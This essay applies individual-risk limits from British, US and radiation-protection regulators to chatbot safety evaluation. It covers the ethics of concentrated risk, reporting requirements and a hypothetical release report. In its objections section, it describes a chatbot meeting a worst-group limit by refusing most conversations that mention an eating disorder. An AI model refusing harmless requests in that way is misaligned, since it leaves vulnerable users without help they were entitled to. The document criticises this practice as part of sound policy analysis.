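A factory can cause very few deaths overall while putting one neighbouring household in serious danger. Regulators of workplaces, air pollution and radiation have dealt with this problem for decades by limiting the risk to the most exposed people as well as the total harm.

### Limits on individual risk in other fields

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set the upper limit of tolerable risk at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Above that limit, the operator has to change or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both groups. Between the two limits, the operator must keep the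 risk as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better than the limits require. It also doesn't treat a low average as proof of safety. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year across Great Britain, which is within the broadly acceptable range. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average.

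The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered three single-number rules for benzene, a pollutant that causes cancer. One would have capped the total at one case a year. The other two would have capped the lifetime risk of the most exposed person, at 1 in 10,000 or one in a million. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) rejected all three as incomplete and adopted a two-step procedure:

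1. EPA estimates the cancer risk of someone who breathes the highest concentration near a plant all day for 70 years. It presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, then weighs that figure with the expected number of cases and the number of people at each level of risk.
2. EPA takes costs into account and tries to bring as many people as possible down to one in a million.

A risk above 1 in 10,000 is harder to justify but not automatically banned, and a lower risk can still be unacceptable if many people are exposed. For one type of chemical plant, the highest individual risk was 2 in 100,000, about 600 people faced a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000, and EPA expected one cancer case nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cost about $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1%, so EPA required none.

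Radiation protection has the most developed method for deciding whose risk to measure. In its 2007 recommendations, the International Commission on Radiological Protection kept the annual radiation dose limit for members of the public at 1 millisievert. It also recommends a lower ceiling, called a dose constraint, for the dose from each source. The commission introduced these constraints because reducing the total dose at reasonable cost can leave a few people with far more than the average. If the dose from a planned source would exceed its constraint, the planners must check whether the constraint is appropriate and whether they can reduce the dose further.

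English regulators apply dose constraints of 0.3 mSv a year for a new source and 0.5 mSv a year for a whole site. According to *Radiological protection of people and the environment*, operators may not pursue any option that would exceed the legal limit in normal operation, and may exceed a constraint only in exceptional circumstances. Where appropriate, they also estimate the total dose to the population and break it down by individual dose.

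The dose that counts is that of the "representative person", who stands for the most highly exposed people. British monitoring teams survey what people near nuclear sites eat and where they spend time, build profiles of their habits, and calculate a dose for each profile. The profile with the highest dose becomes the representative person. On the Cumbrian coast near the Sellafield nuclear site, the representative person ate a lot of crustaceans and received a dose of 0.20 mSv, according to *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024* (2025). Most of that dose came from old discharges from a phosphate plant.

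Even this method doesn't protect everyone, because the profile must reflect typical habits within a small, highly exposed group rather than the extreme habits of one individual. According to slides from ICRP (2004), a limited number of people could exceed the criteria.

These limits apply to deaths, cancers or doses, and nobody knows how often a harmful chatbot conversation leads to a death. Suppose one in 100,000 harmful conversations does, and every user has 100 conversations a year. A user of Model A, with a 0.1% risk of harm per conversation, would have an annual risk of death of 1 in a million, HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. Each of Model B's 5,000 exposed users, with a 10% risk per conversation, would have an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, HSE's boundary for an unacceptable risk. Both models would cause about one death a year among a million users.

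If one harmful conversation in 1,000 led to a death, each person's risk would be 100 times higher, and even Model A's users would be at the upper boundary. An AI standard can therefore copy the structure of these rules, but it can't yet adopt their numbers.

### Whether concentrated risk is worse than spread risk

Philosophers disagree about whether Model B is worse than Model A when each produces 1,000 harmful conversations. On the total-harm view, which utilitarians hold, Model B is worse only if repeated harm to one person does extra damage. Someone harmed by bad luck loses as much as someone a tester could have identified in advance. A limit on individual risk may also increase total harm. If the same money could prevent 50 harmful conversations among Model B's exposed users or 100 among everyone else, the limit might force the developer to prevent the 50.

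The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare individuals' objections one at a time, so many people's small objections can't outweigh one person's serious objection.

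It is less clear how strong a complaint is when someone faces only a risk of harm. In Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, the answer is to discount the complaint by the probability of the harm. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- The first saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
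- The second gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- The third saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 identified children.

The second and third vaccines each lead to about 1,000 deaths, but Frick ranks the second highest and the third lowest. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. The second is therefore in every child's interest when the choice is made. The third is not in the interest of the 1,000 children it is certain to fail.

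Model A resembles the second vaccine. If the developer knows which users are exposed, Model B resembles the third, and on Frick's view it is then worse than Model A even though the total harm is the same.

Rüger objects that this conclusion depends too much on what people happen to know. Suppose doctors have found the 1,000 children for whom the third vaccine will fail, but a computer fault then destroys the list. As far as anyone knows, every child again has a 0.1% chance of dying, so Frick's view permits the vaccine. Rüger argues that nothing important has changed, because the same 1,000 children are still certain to die.

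In a second example, a villain will either kill one of 26 hostages or injure the other 25, leaving each of the injured with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone knows who would die, both Frick and Rüger would save that person. If nobody knows, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.6 if the villain kills one and about 9.5 if he injures 25, so Frick's view permits the killing. Rüger thinks hiding the victim's identity shouldn't matter.

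An untested chatbot is like the vaccine with the missing list, because some users may be highly exposed without anyone knowing who they are. Under Frick's view, a developer could then benefit from not looking. Frick partly avoids this problem by accepting ignorance as a justification only when finding out would take more resources than we can reasonably expect the decision-maker to spend. A developer couldn't use that justification if a few thousand test conversations would reveal the exposed group.

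Rüger prefers to compare complaints after the harm has occurred, as Scanlon originally did. But that approach doesn't favour Model A over Model B either, since both leave some people harmed. In its simple form, it would also forbid ordinary activities such as air travel, because they are almost certain to kill someone eventually.

Who benefits also matters. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980) points out that a small group often bears the risk of a project, such as a power plant, while others benefit. ICRP similarly recommends its strictest band of constraints for people who gain little or nothing directly from their exposure. By this reasoning, someone whose medical record was used to train a model they will never use has a stronger complaint than a user who faces an equal risk.

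In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for equal individual risks conflicts with a preference for avoiding catastrophes. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, there will be exactly one death. If each instead has an independent 50% risk, the expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a 25% chance that both will die.

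For independent risks, the variance of the number of people harmed is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + p_N(1 − p_N),

which is largest for a given total when all the risks are equal. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people about such choices in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982). Most preferred the certain death of one unidentified person among N to a separate 1/N risk for each of them, so they cared more about avoiding several deaths than about equal risks. The philosopher John Broome challenged Keeney's framework rather than the arithmetic. Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, argues that the kind of utility function Keeney used is incompatible with valuing fairness.

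For chatbots with many users, Keeney's conflict is tiny when the risks are independent. With one conversation per user, both models harm about 1,000 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 32 for Model A and 31 for Model B.

Shared causes matter far more. Suppose a faulty update has a 0.1% chance of harming all million users at once and otherwise harms nobody. Each user's risk and the mean are again 0.1%, but the worst outcome is a thousand times larger than Model A's usual total. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that when risks are linked, making them more equal can increase or reduce the danger of a catastrophe. In one of its examples, two people with independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4 have a 1/8 chance of both dying. If each has a risk of 3/8 but the causes never coincide, that chance is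 zero.

A limit on individual risk can't replace a limit on the risk of disasters. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has both, and it treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

A developer can measure how risk is spread before settling the ethical dispute. Even a developer concerned only with total harm needs to know that half of Model B's harmful conversations involve 0.5% of users, because that may be where harm is easiest to prevent. The dispute matters when the standard must specify whether a high individual risk should block a release that would reduce total harm.

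### Seven candidate requirements

| Requirement | Main cost | Main source of error | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the unit of analysis | Almost none | Readers compare rates with different units | Yes |
| Name the groups not tested | Almost none | The developer omits a gap | Yes, with a standard list |
| Report the worst group with its interval and sample size | About 3,000 conversations per group | A group can be worst by chance | Yes |
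| Oversample small high-risk groups | Finding participants or writing realistic prompts | Wrong weights distort the overall rate | Yes, for known groups |
| Estimate query-level risk for severe harms | Hundreds or thousands of answers per prompt | Judge mistakes and untested wordings | Yes, for a limited set of prompts |
| Score privacy per person | Up to hundreds of training runs | Weak canaries | For small models |
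| Publish the distribution of risk across users and the tail average | Linking each user's conversations | Chance failures resemble high risk | Only roughly |

An evaluation standard should include a list of groups for every developer to report on, because otherwise a developer who admits to ten untested groups looks worse than one who admits to none. The list could include every language with more than a certain number of users, several age bands, and common illnesses or disabilities. For each entry, the developer would give a result or write "not tested".

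The sample for each group has to be large enough that safe models usually pass. Suppose a group passes if the test shows with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. With 1,000 conversations per group, that allows at most four failures. A group with a true rate of 0.3% would fail 18% of the time, and a model with 20 such groups would have a 98% chance of failing for at least one of them. With 3,000 conversations per group, the limit rises to 20 failures, and the same model would pass for all 20 groups 99% of the time. That takes 60,000 conversations in total, which is practical if one model simulates the users and another grades the replies.

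Oversampling makes it practical to collect the 3,000 conversations from a small group, but the tester must then weight each group's results by its real share of use. If 3,000 of 20,000 test conversations with Model B came from its exposed users, the unweighted overall failure rate would be about 1.5%, while the real rate is 0.1%.

Query-level estimates are too expensive for every prompt, but feasible for a few hundred that could lead to death or disaster. For 200 prompts, catching failures that occur once in 10,000 answers would take about six million answers with ordinary sampling, or $30,000 at an assumed half a cent each. With the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used, 500 answers per prompt could be enough, which would cost $500 in total. Testing 25 wordings of each prompt would raise this to $12,500. The researchers showed these savings only on small models, so a developer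 should check some estimates against ordinary sampling.

For privacy, Aerni and colleagues recommend reporting the risk to the most exposed records, and Knolle and colleagues recommend scoring each patient. Developers of small medical models can do this now by training 200 versions. Developers of large language models, who usually train only once, would instead have to plant documents about invented people in the training data. They would need to leave out at least 1,000 of these people to measure a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%, and they would need better methods for inventing people who are as exposed as the most exposed real ones.

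The tail average across users is the hardest to measure, because a few failures may just be bad luck. Suppose each of Model A's million users has a true failure risk of 0.1% per conversation, and a tester samples 20 conversations from each user and ranks the users by observed failure rate. About 2% of users will have at least one failure by chance, so the worst 1% will all have an observed rate of 5% or more. The tester would report a tail average for Model A at least as high as Model B's true figure of 5%.

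Splitting the data corrects much of this error, as it does for worst groups. If the tester uses ten of each user's conversations to pick the worst 1% of users, then measures those users' failure rate in their other ten, the result would be about 0.1% for Model A and 3.3% for Model B. Model B's rate isn't higher because ten conversations aren't enough to identify all the exposed users. The split estimate tends to be too low, but it clearly separates the two models. It requires permission to link each person's conversations and a judge that is accurate on real conversations, so for now a standard could require it only in trials with volunteers.

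### A specimen report

A hypothetical developer plans to replace its chatbot with a new version. The chatbot has a million weekly users, who each hold ten conversations a week. Before testing, the developer decides not to release a version if the upper end of the 95% interval for any group's rate of seriously harmful conversations is above 2.5%. It then fills in this report, with 95% intervals in brackets.

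| Item | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Conversations | Conversations |
| Mean failure rate, from 100,000 random conversations | 0.20% (0.17% to 0.23%) | 0.12% (0.10% to 0.14%) |
| New version's worst group of 20: people who mention an eating disorder (0.2% of users), from 3,000 fresh conversations | 1.2% (0.8% to 1.7%) | 5.0% (4.3% to 5.8%) |
| Harmless requests refused, same group | 2.0% | 2.1% |
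| Tail average for the worst 1% of users, from a trial with volunteers | At least 0.2% | At least 0.5% |
| Highest query-level risk among 200 severe prompts, with 25 wordings each | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Share of invented people identified as members, with 1% false positives | 6% | 5% |
| Groups not tested | Users under 18, people with several illnesses, speakers of 30 languages | Same |

The new version is much better on average. It would reduce seriously harmful conversations from 20,000 to 12,000 a week. But for the 2,000 users who mention an eating disorder, harmful conversations would rise from 240 to 1,000. This group is so small that its failures contribute only 0.01 percentage points to the mean.

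The developer's own rule blocks the release, although the new version would cause less total harm than the current one. The developer could instead release the new version but send conversations that mention an eating disorder to the current version. If its detector caught 90% of these conversations, the group would have about 316 harmful conversations a week and the total would be about 11,300. This is better than releasing the new version for everyone, even judged only by total harm.

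The developer would still have to test this arrangement. In another 3,000 conversations from the group, it could expect about 47 failures, or 1.6%, and an interval with an upper end of about 2.1%, which would satisfy the rule. A developer who saw only the mean would have had no reason to look for this arrangement.

If no such fix existed, the decision would depend on the ethical dispute. A rule like HSE's would stop the release except in exceptional circumstances, while a procedure like EPA's would weigh the higher individual risk against 8,000 fewer harmful conversations a week.

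### Objections to rules about the worst case

Critics can object that worst-case estimates are too noisy or pessimistic to base decisions on. HSE itself warns that limits on individual risk can lead regulators to rely on unrealistic scenarios, which causes needless alarm and disproportionate costs. Similarly, an AI tester could invent a user with ten rare problems and find that no chatbot advises this person safely.

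Radiation protection avoids much of this problem by basing its profiles on surveys of real habits and excluding extreme individuals. The EPA treats its limit as a presumption that other evidence can overturn. An AI standard could combine the two approaches by drawing profiles from real use and retesting a group on fresh prompts when its result is too high. It should block the release only if the second result is also too high. This protects developers from false alarms, but some people with very unusual needs will remain outside the tested profiles.

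A developer could also choose groups that make its model look safer. If it merged Model B's 5,000 exposed users with 45,000 others, the group's failure rate would fall from 10% to about 1%. To prevent this, someone other than the developer should define the main groups before testing begins, and an outside auditor should be able to add a few that the developer doesn't know about. The tail average is harder to manipulate, but a developer could still dilute it by averaging over the worst 10% of users instead of the worst 1%, so the standard should fix that share too.

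A developer can test vulnerable groups without collecting sensitive data about every user's illness, ethnicity or age. Collecting that data would create a new risk for the people the testing is meant to protect. The developer can instead use invented profiles, as Kempermann and colleagues did, or recruit volunteers and delete their data afterwards. For the eating disorder group, 300 volunteers with ten conversations each would supply the 3,000 conversations.

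Conversations from the same person tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.05, the 3,000 conversations provide about as much information as 2,070 independent ones. To get the equivalent of 3,000 independent conversations, the developer would need about 435 volunteers instead of 300. Volunteers may also differ from people who would not agree to take part, and this bias is harder to correct.

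A worst-group rule could lead to more over-refusal for the people it is supposed to help. In the specimen report, the developer could meet the 2.5% limit on paper by refusing about 60% of conversations that mention an eating disorder. That would prevent about 600 harmful conversations a week, but the chatbot would refuse around 11,400 others that it would have handled safely. ICRP sets no dose limits for patients for a similar reason, because a limit could make their diagnosis or treatment less effective and do more harm than good. An AI standard should therefore require developers to report the rates of both harmful conversations and over-refusal for each high-risk group, and a developer shouldn't be able to pass by lowering one rate by raising the other.

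The last objection is that a developer might improve the worst case only by making other people worse off. If it replaced Model B with a model that failed every user in 4% of conversations, the worst-group risk would fall from 10% to 4%. A reasonable standard should not count that as progress, because with one conversation per user, harmful conversations would rise from 1,000 to 40,000.

The standard can rule this out by using the worst-group rate as a limit and not as the quantity to minimise. Among the versions whose group rates m_g are all below a limit L, the developer would choose the one with the lowest mean:

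minimise m, subject to m_g ≤ L for every group g.

ICRP's dose constraints work in much the same way. Planners consider only options that keep individual doses below a ceiling, then choose the best of them. If no version of a product meets the limit, the developer has to change the product or justify an exception.

The developer also has to count any risk that a safety measure moves to someone else. HSE guidance on keeping risks as low as is reasonably practicable, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, gives the example of a site that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of in bulk. This makes the neighbours safer but increases the risk to the workers who change the drums, so the operator has to weigh that added risk against the benefit. For a chatbot, the comparison would include other groups' failure and refusal rates before and after each change.
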